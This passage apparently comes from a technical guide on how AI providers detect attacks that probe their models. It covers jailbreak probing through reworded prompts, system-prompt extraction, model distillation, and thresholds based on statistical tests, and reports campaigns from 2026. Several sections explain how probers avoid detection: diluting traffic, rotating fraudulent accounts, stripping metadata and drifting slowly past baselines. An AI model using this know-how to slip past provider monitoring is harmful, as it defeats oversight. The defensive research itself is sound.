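A large Q is unlikely if the order is random. When Q compares only neighbouring scores (h = 1), fifteen scores falling in equal steps give an r₁ of 0.8 and a Q of 11.7. A Q at least that large would occur by chance about 0.06% of the time. Six scores falling in equal steps give an r₁ of 0.5 and a Q of 2.4, which chance would match or exceed about 12% of the time. Lee and colleagues flag a group when this probability is below 2.5%, so a very short run usually isn't enough.

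They tested the detector on four kinds of sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 images per sequence. The table gives the number flagged on CIFAR-10. The tuned version of Blacklight uses the settings that gave it the highest overall accuracy.

| Sequence | Blacklight, standard | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a fooling image | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
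| One image with random noise added | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Standard Blacklight can't distinguish a camera from an attacker, and tuning it to stop flagging the camera makes it miss nearly half the attacks. Adding the scores avoided this trade-off, both here and on ImageNet, where the new detector again flagged every attack and nothing else. There were no false alarms in 300 harmless sequences, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

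A second test is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues hid 20 attacks from each method in a stream of 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. They report a detection rate of 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their average false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, where Blacklight's was 0.42. However, in this test they define the false-positive rate as the share of flagged images that were harmless, not the share of harmless images that were flagged. A rate of 0.06 would therefore mean that about 64 of the 7,000 harmless images were flagged, which is less than 1%. They also shuffled the camera stills, which removes any gradual change in the scores and so makes false alarms less likely.

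The successive stills in the first test are better evidence, but stills from other cameras may be harder to distinguish from an attack. For example, as dusk falls over a car park, the model's confidence that it sees a car could decline as steadily as it does during an attack. The method also needs more queries than Blacklight to identify an attack, averaging about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

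### What carries over to language models

Li and colleagues also tried Blacklight on a classifier of film reviews. They replaced each word with its embedding, then rounded and hashed the numbers as they had done with pixels. Blacklight detected every attack by three methods that make small changes to a text, typically at the second query, and its false-positive rate was 0.49%. The test compared prompts, not outputs. It also used film reviews by different people, which are rarely near-copies of each other, so a business that sends the same template all day would cause far more false alarms.

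Small steps are harder to follow when the output is text. A slight change to an image usually shifts a classifier's score only a little, whereas adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the answer. The model's random word choice also adds variation, so a provider can't assume that similar prompts will produce a smooth series of outputs.

Delta Similarity would need to be adapted for text embeddings. If every pair of outputs has the same cosine similarity s, the dot product of two successive changes is s − 1 and the squared length of each change is 2 − 2s, so Delta Similarity is −0.5 whatever s is. A run of reworded refusals with similarities of 0.95 would score the same as a run of unrelated answers with similarities of 0.1. Real similarities vary from pair to pair, but a provider would at least have to record the size of each change as well as its direction.

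A provider whose safety filter gives each request a risk score could run the Ljung–Box test on those scores. The test distinguishes an attacker from a camera, whose images don't depend on the model's answers, but it may not distinguish an attacker from a persistent customer. A customer who rewords a reasonable question after a refusal is also choosing each request in response to the last output, so the risk scores may drift just as they do in an attack.

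Recent defences for language models follow requests over time, but mainly by examining the prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for people trying to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives to a model. AdvGuard links prompts whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold set using ordinary prompts. It then scores each connected group by adding up the similarities of its linked pairs. Ten prompts that all resemble one another form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the score rises quickly as someone keeps rewording a request. The score would rise just as quickly for a popular question, and it doesn't depend on the order of the prompts.

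Other work concerns harmful tasks that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a benchmark for this and found that splitting tasks was effective, but that defences which keep a history of requests were promising. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares several such defences:

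- One searches an index of all customers' requests for similar ones and repeats the decisions made on them.
- Another clusters requests as they arrive and sends suspicious clusters to a model that acts as judge.
- A third has the judge read a running summary together with the new request.

Some of the original systems also used the model's responses, but the comparison adapted them to use only requests and their history, so its results can't show whether outputs would help. Detecting a hundred versions of one question may also require a different defence from connecting the parts of a split task, since those parts may have little in common.

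Three patterns in the outputs seem worth testing on language models. They are proposals, with no measured detection or false-positive rates.

A successful test of the model's limits would produce **a run of refusals followed by an answer**. For each answered request, the provider can count how many similar prompts the model refused just before it. A nurse who rewords her question may produce the same pattern, but she will probably stop once she has the answer, while a tester is more likely to try the successful wording on other forbidden subjects. The pattern can also arise by chance. If a model refuses a certain prompt half the time, someone who sends it seven times has a 1 in 128 chance of getting six refusals and then an answer. The provider can rerun the last refused prompt several times to check whether the new wording led to the answer.

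**Shrinking edits** can occur when someone is trying to find exactly where the model starts to refuse. The number of words changed between successive prompts might fall from 40 to 22, 9, 4 and 1. Someone polishing a cover letter also makes smaller and smaller edits, but gets a letter back each time. The pattern is more suspicious if the outputs keep switching between refusals and answers as the edits shrink.

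The same number of attempts at each question suggests that a program is doing the rewording. A simple program might try exactly eight versions of every question, while a person may give up after two attempts at one and eleven at the next. Ordinary software also resends requests automatically when a server is overloaded, so before counting attempts, the provider should exclude any request that ended in a technical error.

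## Setting a threshold against ordinary traffic

Suppose two accounts both have a mean output similarity of 0.6 this week. That is normal for the first, a dental practice whose appointment reminders have scored about 0.6 every week for a year. It is a large change for the second, a translator whose outputs usually score about 0.15. The translator may have started probing the model or may have taken on a long technical manual.

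Because no similarity value is suspicious in itself, a provider has to measure how ordinary traffic scores, choose a threshold that few ordinary windows cross, and revise that threshold as its customers change. Researchers have tested ways of doing this on images and prompts, and a provider could apply the same procedures to outputs.

### PRADA and the bell curve

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to detect people copying an image classifier by examining each customer's images separately. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to do the same. Someone copying the model often makes new images by shifting earlier ones by a fixed amount, so a few distances keep recurring. Slides from Aalto University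 (2019), where the team worked, summarize the assumption as attack queries focusing on a few areas.

PRADA processes each new image in four steps:

1. The model labels the image, and PRADA measures the distance to the closest stored image with the same label.
2. It records this distance. It stores the image for later comparisons only if the distance isn't unusually small, which saves memory.
3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then runs the Shapiro–Wilk test on the rest, which gives a number W that is close to 1 for a normal distribution.
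4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

The model's output therefore decides which images PRADA compares, but the distances are between inputs.

Juuti and colleagues tried PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of road signs. PRADA raised no false alarms on the digit classifier with δ at 0.96, but δ had to be 0.87 to avoid them on the sign classifier. This was because a simulated self-driving car sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. Pictures of the same sign were close together and far from pictures of other signs, so the distances didn't form a bell curve.

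With δ at 0.87, PRADA missed one of the four attacks on the sign classifier. At 0.94 it caught all four, usually within 440 queries, and the false-positive rate was 0.1% for the simulated customers other than the car. The car set off many false alarms at that setting, so the right threshold depended on the customer even for a single model.

Later results also undermine the assumption about distances. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA can't separate ordinary queries from copying queries when the copier uses natural images from another collection. Liu and colleagues tested two detectors built for images on text prompts, and both flagged ordinary streams about as often as extraction streams. PRADA, in its original form, flagged 51.6% of ordinary streams and 49.0% of extraction streams, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%.

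### Comparing a window with baseline traffic

A provider can avoid guessing the shape of ordinary traffic by comparing each window with a sample of it. Liu and colleagues do this for prompts with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. For a window T with m embeddings t₁ to tₘ, and a reference window R of baseline traffic with n embeddings r₁ to rₙ, it is

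$$\text{MMD}^2(T,R) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(t_i,t_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(r_i,r_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i,r_j)$$

The kernel k measures the similarity between two embeddings. The simplest kernel is the dot product, which equals cosine similarity if every embedding has length 1. The formula adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the baseline, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two.

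$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{s}_T + \bar{s}_R - 2\,\bar{s}_{TR}$$

The first term is the mean pairwise similarity from the section on measures. The table gives invented values for four windows, compared with a baseline whose mean similarity is 0.15.

| Window | Similarity within the window | Similarity to the baseline | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix of subjects | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Many versions of one answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
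| Usual variety, new subjects | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Unusually even coverage | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

An upper limit on similarity within the window would catch only a window with many versions of one answer. MMD² also rises for the other two unusual windows, because crowding, a change of subject and excessive variety all move a window away from the baseline. But a provider can't tell from the score which of them happened. A harmless change of subject scores 0.26 here, not far below the 0.35 for a window full of near-copies. A provider should therefore keep the three averages as well as the total.

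With the dot product as its kernel, MMD² also misses some clusters because it compares only the average embedding of each sample. Suppose baseline embeddings point north, east, south and west equally often, while a window's embeddings point only north and south, also equally often. Both sets average to zero, so MMD² is zero even though the window is missing half the subjects.

Liu and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which avoids this problem:

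$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For embeddings of length 1, this kernel still rises with cosine similarity, but close matches count for much more than distant ones. In the example with compass directions, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.10 for large windows. The width σ determines how close a match has to be to count for much. Liu and colleagues set it from the median distance between ordinary prompts, then average the results for 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that width.

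### A threshold from ordinary traffic alone

Setting the threshold requires no examples of probing. Liu and colleagues used 80% of their ordinary prompts as the baseline. They drew 1,000 pairs of windows from it, calculated MMD² for each pair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. To score a new window, they compared it with 20 reference windows from the baseline and averaged the results. They measured false positives on windows drawn from the remaining 20%.

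The 95th-percentile threshold flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows, rather than the expected 5%. This is probably because the threshold came from single comparisons, while each new window's score is an average of 20, which varies less. If the reference windows were independent, ordinary scores would have a little over half the spread of single comparisons, so they would seldom reach the threshold. Consistent with this, the false-positive rate was 5.3% when Liu and colleagues used one reference window instead of 20. With five, it was 0.3%. A provider that adopts the method should measure its false-positive rate on separate traffic instead of inferring it from the percentile.

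### What the test detected

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of extraction prompts with ordinary ones. Some extraction prompts were medical questions written by a program, others were reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and the rest came from Wikipedia text. The ordinary prompts included medical questions from real chatbot conversations, film reviews, news articles and quiz questions. The researchers varied the share of extraction prompts in each window of 1,500 prompts.

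They also adapted older detectors to the same windows and calibrated them on the same ordinary prompts. The adapted PRADA uses distances between neighbouring prompts. The adapted SEAT counts the pairs in a window that are more similar than 99% of ordinary pairs, since extraction queries often have an unusual similarity structure (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025). CAP scores coverage. Mahalanobis distance measures how far prompts lie from the centre of the baseline, allowing for the baseline's spread in each direction. The table gives the percentage of windows each detector flagged.

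| Detector | Ordinary windows | 5% extraction | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

When extraction made up only 5% of traffic, the most diluted case, Mahalanobis distance detected more of it than MMD but also flagged almost fifty times as many ordinary windows. The comparison would be fairer at equal false-positive rates. On five of the pairings, lowering MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile raised its detection rate at the 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, and its false-positive rate from 0.0% to 1.6%. MMD's stricter threshold therefore probably explains some of its lower detection rate at that share.

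The false-positive rates are less certain than they look. On the medical prompts, Mahalanobis distance averaged 33.3% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, the result you would get if it flagged every ordinary window in one run and none in the other two. All 50 ordinary windows in a run came from the same held-out prompts, so a detector is likely to flag or pass them together. MMD's rate of 0.3% is about 6 of 2,100 windows. Many of those 2,100 windows must have shared prompts, because 50 windows with no prompts in common would need 75,000 held-out prompts, and several of the datasets are smaller than that.

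MMD's detection rate also varied widely around its average, from 4% to 100% across pairings at a 5% share. Four of the ordinary datasets appeared twice, once with extraction prompts made of random words and once with Wikipedia sentences. MMD flagged an average of 82.5% of windows with 5% random words, but only 18% of those with 5% Wikipedia sentences. At a 10% share, it flagged at least 99% of windows in 12 pairings and 51% to 61% in the other two, both using Wikipedia sentences.

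The choice of encoder mattered less. Across five encoders, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, while detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%. An attacker who chose prompts closer to ordinary traffic reduced detection at a 5% share but got a worse copy of the model, as the first section described.

### Thresholds in both directions

The older detectors in the table use two-sided thresholds, the two-directional rule from the first section. Liu and colleagues found that, compared with one-sided thresholds, these raised the average detection rate across the five extraction shares by 44.3 percentage points for SEAT, 39.4 for CAP, 30.4 for PRADA and 22.8 for DATE, the text-anomaly detector from the first section.

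Whether a prober's prompts are more or less varied than ordinary traffic depends as much on the ordinary traffic as on the prober. Prompts built from a template are more similar to one another than most ordinary prompts are. But if the ordinary traffic consists only of film reviews, a prober who sends encyclopedia sentences may well produce more varied prompts.

The false-positive rate also rose for SEAT and CAP, as noted in the first section, but stayed at 4.0% for DATE. A provider that wants to flag 5% of ordinary windows in total can set the limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. MMD needs only an upper limit, because departures in any direction increase it.

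### Why diluted probing needs large windows

The formula for MMD explains why detection falls so sharply when extraction is a small part of a window. If D is the MMD² between pure extraction traffic and the baseline, and ρ is the share of the window that comes from extraction, then apart from chance variation

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \rho^2 D$$

When extraction makes up 10% of a window, the score is 1/100 of the score for pure extraction, and at 5% it falls to 1/400. Chance variation in the scores of ordinary windows is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a provider needs a window about four times as large to detect half the share equally well.

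Liu and colleagues' measurements on five pairings fit this pattern. With 100 prompts per window, MMD flagged 1.2% of windows with a 5% share of extraction and 4.8% of those with a 10% share. With 1,500 prompts, it flagged 74.4% and 93.6%. The false-positive rate stayed between 0.0% and 1.2% throughout. (The 59.0% in the table is lower than 74.4% because it covers all 14 pairings.)

By the same rule, detecting a 1% share as reliably as a 5% share would take 37,500 prompts. In the earlier example, extraction requests were 16,000 of 100 million, or 0.016%. Detecting that share would take a window of about 150 million prompts, more than the provider received in those two days. Even with that many prompts, small shifts in what customers ask about would hide the difference. Larger windows can't make up for a share this small, so the provider has to pool related requests first, as the second section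 described.

### Probing inside the baseline

The baseline should contain only ordinary traffic, but a provider can't be sure that nobody was probing when it collected the sample. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of probing traffic in the baseline by mixing in extraction prompts and recalculating the threshold. The table gives the percentage of windows flagged.

| Extraction in the baseline | Ordinary windows | Windows with 5% extraction | Windows with 10% extraction |
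|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

These results look strange until one applies the formula again. With extraction in the baseline as well, MMD² depends on the difference between the two shares:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = (\rho_T - \rho_R)^2 D$$

Here ρ_T is the share of extraction in the window and ρ_R is the share in the baseline. When both are 5%, the difference is zero, and MMD flags almost nothing. It flags an ordinary window 62.7% of the time when the baseline contains 5% extraction, and a window with 5% extraction 59.7% of the time when the baseline is clean. The rates are similar because the shares differ by five points in both cases, and MMD measures how different the window is from the baseline without identifying which of them contains the probing.

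A provider would notice heavy contamination because the detector would suddenly flag most of its customers. Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because the false-positive rate doesn't change, but detection falls by almost half when extraction makes up 5% of a window. The detector still caught every window made up entirely of extraction, at every level of contamination.

### How far the results carry over

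Liu and colleagues used public datasets instead of a provider's traffic. In each pairing, they randomly sampled the baseline and the ordinary windows from the same collection, so the test included no changes in traffic from new customers, product launches or exam weeks. The 0.3% false-positive rate is therefore close to a best case.

The experiment also can't distinguish detecting extraction from detecting an unfamiliar subject. MMD flagged every window in which 5% of the prompts came from Wikipedia and the rest were long film reviews. It would presumably have done the same if an ordinary customer, such as an encyclopedia publisher, had sent those Wikipedia sentences. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a third kind of window containing ordinary requests on subjects missing from the baseline.

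The medical pairing is more realistic, because the extraction prompts and the ordinary prompts were both about medicine, and the ordinary ones came from real conversations with a chatbot. MMD flagged every window with at least 10% extraction prompts. At 5%, it flagged 46.7% of windows on average, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three runs.

In a second experiment in October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*) tested MMD on prompts that are much harder to tell from ordinary ones. They used windows of 50 prompts from two extraction methods. MMD flagged all 20 windows from the first method, which starts with three questions and generates the rest through templates and follow-up questions. It flagged none of the 20 windows from the second, which takes prompts from a fixed collection, four-fifths of which came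 from real chatbot conversations. SEAT performed similarly, flagging 100% of the first method's windows and 5% of the second's.

The small windows probably don't explain the failure, since in the earlier study MMD detected nearly all pure extraction even in windows of 100. More likely, MMD failed because the prompts were ordinary. If a prober's prompts come from the same population as the customers' prompts, no comparison of the two can separate them. The October experiment can't establish a false-positive rate, because it had only four ordinary windows. MMD flagged none of them, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 50%.

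### Running the test on outputs

Liu and colleagues used only the text of the prompts, but nothing in the formula requires that. A provider could run the same test on outputs as follows:

1. Take a sample of past outputs from traffic it believes to be ordinary, and record the model version, language and task type of each.
2. Set aside refusals and remove fixed formats and stock phrases, as described in the section on preparing text.
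3. Embed the outputs and calculate MMD² between many pairs of ordinary windows to set the threshold.
4. Compare each new window of outputs with several reference windows of the same size and the same mix of languages and task types.

This is an extension of the published method, and its detection and false-positive rates are unknown. It should help with the disguised vaccine questions from the second section, but it would do little against a prober who uses real customers' prompts, because the answers would resemble those in ordinary traffic.

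A provider could also test prompts and outputs together, by multiplying a kernel for the prompts p by a kernel for the outputs o:

$$k\big((p,o),(p',o')\big) = k_P(p,p')\,k_O(o,o')$$

A combined test counts two requests as similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. This would reveal unusual combinations that separate tests of prompts and outputs miss. If cooking and algebra are both common in the baseline, a run of cooking prompts that produce algebra could fail to raise the score on either separate test, but it would score highly on the combined test. The combined test has more to estimate, so it would probably need larger windows.

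### Different customers, different thresholds

A threshold set on pooled traffic doesn't work for individual accounts. Suppose a provider's pooled outputs have a mean similarity of 0.12 to each other, the dental practice's reminders have a mean similarity of 0.6 to each other, and the mean similarity between the two sets is 0.15. With the dot-product kernel, MMD² is 0.12 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.42. Comparing random windows of pooled traffic would give scores close to zero, so a threshold based on those scores would flag the practice every week. It would also flag most other businesses, because one customer's outputs are nearly always less varied than everyone's combined.

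The provider can instead compare each account with accounts that use the model in a similar way. Appointment reminders, review labelling, programming help and general chat would each have their own baseline and threshold. In the PRADA experiment, δ could then have been 0.94 for customers who sent single photographs and 0.87 for the self-driving car.

The drawback of grouping customers is that each threshold then depends on fewer accounts. If a group has 40 accounts with one window each, its 95th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores, so one unusual customer can change it a lot. The provider can merge small groups or use several weeks of traffic from each account, although windows from the same customer are too similar to count as independent evidence. It also shouldn't rely on what customers say about their business, since a prober could claim to be a labelling company and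 get a looser threshold.

Comparing an account with its own past avoids grouping and would flag the translator but not the dentist. But it detects only changes, so if an account has been used for probing since it opened, its baseline consists entirely of probing and the difference in the formula is zero. New accounts have no past, so the provider could compare them with other customers' first weeks.

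Whichever baseline it uses, a provider has to consider the number of windows it checks as well as the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.3%, checking 100,000 ordinary windows a day would produce 300 false alarms.

### When ordinary traffic changes

Ordinary traffic changes over time. Students ask about exams in May, a new tax form produces a month of nearly identical questions, and a customer adds a feature that doubles its requests. A baseline set in January will make some of this traffic look suspicious by June. Liu and colleagues recommend building the baseline from trusted traffic, controlling what is added to it later, recalculating the threshold regularly, and checking the threshold on recent windows of ordinary traffic.

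Updating the baseline frequently makes slow probing harder to detect. Suppose extraction grows from nothing to 10% of a provider's traffic over ten weeks, one percentage point a week, and the provider replaces its baseline every week. Each window then differs from its baseline by one point, so MMD² is 1/25 of what a 5% share would produce against a clean baseline, and the provider would probably never notice. A ten-week-old baseline would show the full ten-point difference, along with everything else that had changed since then.

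It therefore makes sense to keep both a recent baseline and an older, carefully checked one. If a window matches the recent baseline but not the older one, traffic has changed gradually, and the provider can look at which clusters have grown. The provider can also wait a few weeks before adding new traffic to either baseline, so that staff can investigate alerts first.

The provider should remove from the baseline only the windows that an investigation has confirmed as probing. If it removes every flagged window, the threshold falls each time it is recalculated. Suppose the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of ordinary windows, and the provider discards the flagged 5% before recalculating it. The new threshold is the 95th percentile of what remains, which is only about the 90th percentile of all ordinary windows. If the provider repeats this with fresh traffic each month, after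 ten recalculations it will be flagging 43% of ordinary windows, even though its customers haven't changed.

A new version of the model can change the length, layout and wording of answers for every customer overnight, even if their prompts stay the same. The old output baseline then no longer applies. Before release, the provider can run a sample of the baseline prompts through the new version and build a new baseline from the answers. Until it has done so, a test on prompts is safer than a test on outputs.

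## Combining similarity with account, timing and payment signals

A similarity threshold is useful only if a window contains enough of the prober's requests. In several of the campaigns Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, a single account sent far too few requests. The table gives the providers' counts, and its last two columns assume that the activity was split evenly across accounts.

| Campaign, as the provider describes it | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day | Time for one account to fill a window of 1,500 |
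|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, copying Claude, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 | 2 days |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai), extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 | 5 days |
| Xiaomi, replaying its users' conversations to Claude | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 | 4 months |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests to Claude | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 | 9 months |
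| Extraction of reasoning from OpenAI's models | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | about 2 | 2 years |

The first four rows come from Anthropic's September report on misuse, and the last is OpenAI's count as The Tribune reported it. OpenAI later found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and says it had shut the campaign down by 28 July, four weeks after the first requests. A detector that needed 1,500 outputs from each account would not have had enough data by then.

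Similarity within one account doesn't reveal the other accounts in a campaign, even when each account is busy. In February, Anthropic disclosed exchanges that came through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each sent at least 3,400 requests on average. That is enough to fill two windows, but a provider that caught one account would have found only a few thousand of the 3.4 million requests. Moonshot's campaign also used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made it hard for Anthropic to recognise as one operation.

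Similarity may also fail to reveal probing, at any volume, when the requests began as real people's conversations, as with the resold traffic in the second section. Anthropic says the requests in both the Xiaomi and Moonshot rows began this way.

### The providers' evidence and the denials

These figures come from the companies that own the models, and neither has published its similarity measures, thresholds or the number of customers it flagged by mistake. In the Senate testimony, Toner was careful to attribute that judgment to Anthropic, describing the exchanges as ones that the company "judged to be distillation attempts".

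OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the extraction worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

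Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but this was before the September reports, so the denial doesn't address the claims about relayed requests or extracted reasoning. eSecurity Planet reports that on 9 September China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Few people dispute that description, but there is disagreement over whether these companies used distillation without permission and through fake accounts. Outsiders can't settle that from what the providers have published.

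### How an account behaves

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, contains the main official list of warning signs. It recommends monitoring high throughput, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and the ratio between what a subscriber pays and uses.

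High volume alone is weak evidence of probing. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The retailer in the first section sends about twice as many when it labels 200,000 reviews overnight. Volume is mostly useful for identifying which accounts would matter if they turned out to be probing.

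Maximum use from the moment an account opens is a more specific signal, because most customers start with a few experiments and grow as they build something. A prober who has just lost an account needs the replacement to take over its load at once. But an honest company moving a finished application from another provider will also send its full traffic from the first day.

The subscription ratio applies to flat-rate plans. It is not unusual for a person who pays $200 a month to use the model for work that would cost $300 at API prices. If the same plan produces $6,000 of usage, several people or a program may be behind it. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the accused companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. But a programmer who leaves coding agents running every night could also reach a high ratio alone.

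Two further signs can help tell these cases apart. According to Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, the agencies also look for accounts used from several network addresses and with several user agents, and for use around the clock with no idle periods. (A user agent is the line of text a program sends to identify itself to a server.) The lone programmer's agents may run around the clock, but they probably run from one or two machines. The article says that any one of these signs might mean nothing and that the agencies are relying on the combination. How reliable the combination is depends on how often the signs have the same innocent cause.

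### What connects one account to another

Shared payment details help link accounts because a card is harder to replace than a prompt. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. But fraud makes this link less reliable. Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, with virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections. Each account can have its own card number and residential IP address, and so appear to belong to a different household.

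Request metadata is the information sent with a prompt, such as the network address and the version of the software that sent it. It provided some of the most specific evidence in the February cases. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched metadata in the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. But operators can remove metadata. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, the advisory describes software that does this automatically and routes requests centrally across models and providers. A provider therefore shouldn't treat missing metadata as a sign of innocence.

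Extracting reasoning leaves a more direct link between accounts. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI sends its models' reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The operators took blocks from one conversation and submitted them in another. A provider could put an account number and a conversation number inside each block before encrypting it. If a block comes back from a different account, the provider knows that the two accounts have exchanged data, even if each has sent only one request. An honest company that spreads a conversation over several of its own keys would also trigger this check, so the provider should first group each customer's keys.

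Providers can find some links only by combining their data. Anthropic reports that Zhipu aimed a distillation campaign at another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The grading requests alone would have looked to Anthropic much like a researcher's evaluation, while the other company would have seen the questions but not what happened to the answers. This is one reason the agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

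### Timing and SynchroTrap

Coordinated activity can also expose accounts. The best-known system for detecting it, SynchroTrap, comes from social networks. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) reasoned that someone who controls thousands of fake accounts has a limited number of network addresses and a job to finish, so the accounts will repeatedly do the same things at about the same time.

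SynchroTrap matches two actions if they share a feature, such as the network address or the page "liked", and happen close together in time. It measures how similar two accounts are by the Jaccard overlap of their actions, links the pairs above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. Facebook and Instagram used it, and within one month it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns.

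A provider could do the same with API requests. For example, it could divide the week into 1,008 ten-minute slots and list the slots in which each account was active. Two accounts that are each active in 50 slots, at unrelated times, will share about 50 × 50/1,008 = 2.5 slots out of the 97.5 they use between them, an overlap of 0.03. If a program sends work to both accounts whenever it runs, they might share 40 slots out of 60, an overlap of 0.67.

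Shared office hours also produce overlap. If both accounts belong to people who work the same 40 hours, only 240 slots are available, and the expected overlap rises to 0.12. Two accounts that run day and night will overlap completely, whoever owns them. For busy accounts, the provider should compare the rises and falls in their traffic after subtracting the usual daily pattern.

Chance matches between unrelated accounts become much rarer if the provider compares content as well as timing, counting a match only when two accounts receive outputs in the same cluster within the same ten minutes. Unrelated users in one time zone share working hours, but they seldom ask about the same narrow subject at the same times throughout a week. The method still needs repeated matches, so it would be of little use against accounts that send four requests each.

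Accounts' reactions to outside events are also informative. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A single account that switches quickly may belong to a keen user, or its software may always select the newest model. It is harder to explain in these ways why several hundred accounts with no apparent connection would all move about half their traffic within the same hour.

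A ban can also cause traffic to move between accounts. After Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. The provider can look for accounts that begin producing the same kinds of output soon after a ban, which would link accounts that were never active at the same time.

An operator's earlier experiments may also help link its accounts. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If new accounts begin with wording that has appeared only in one operator's earlier tests, the provider has a reason to connect them to that operator.

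### Rules in stages

The simplest way to combine signals is to apply one rule after another and examine only the accounts that pass them all. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 are used for probing, and three signals with the following invented rates.

| Signal | Probing accounts with it | Ordinary accounts with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output similarity above the threshold | 90% | 0.3% | 300 |
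| Same payment card as accounts under other names | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Activity synchronised with other accounts | 30% | 3% | 10 |

The similarity rule leaves 90 probing accounts and about 3,000 ordinary ones. Requiring a shared card reduces these to 36 and 60. How many of those also pass the timing rule depends on how often card sharing and synchronised timing occur together. If 60% of the probing accounts that share a card are also synchronised, and 30% of the ordinary ones are, about 22 probing accounts and 18 ordinary ones remain.

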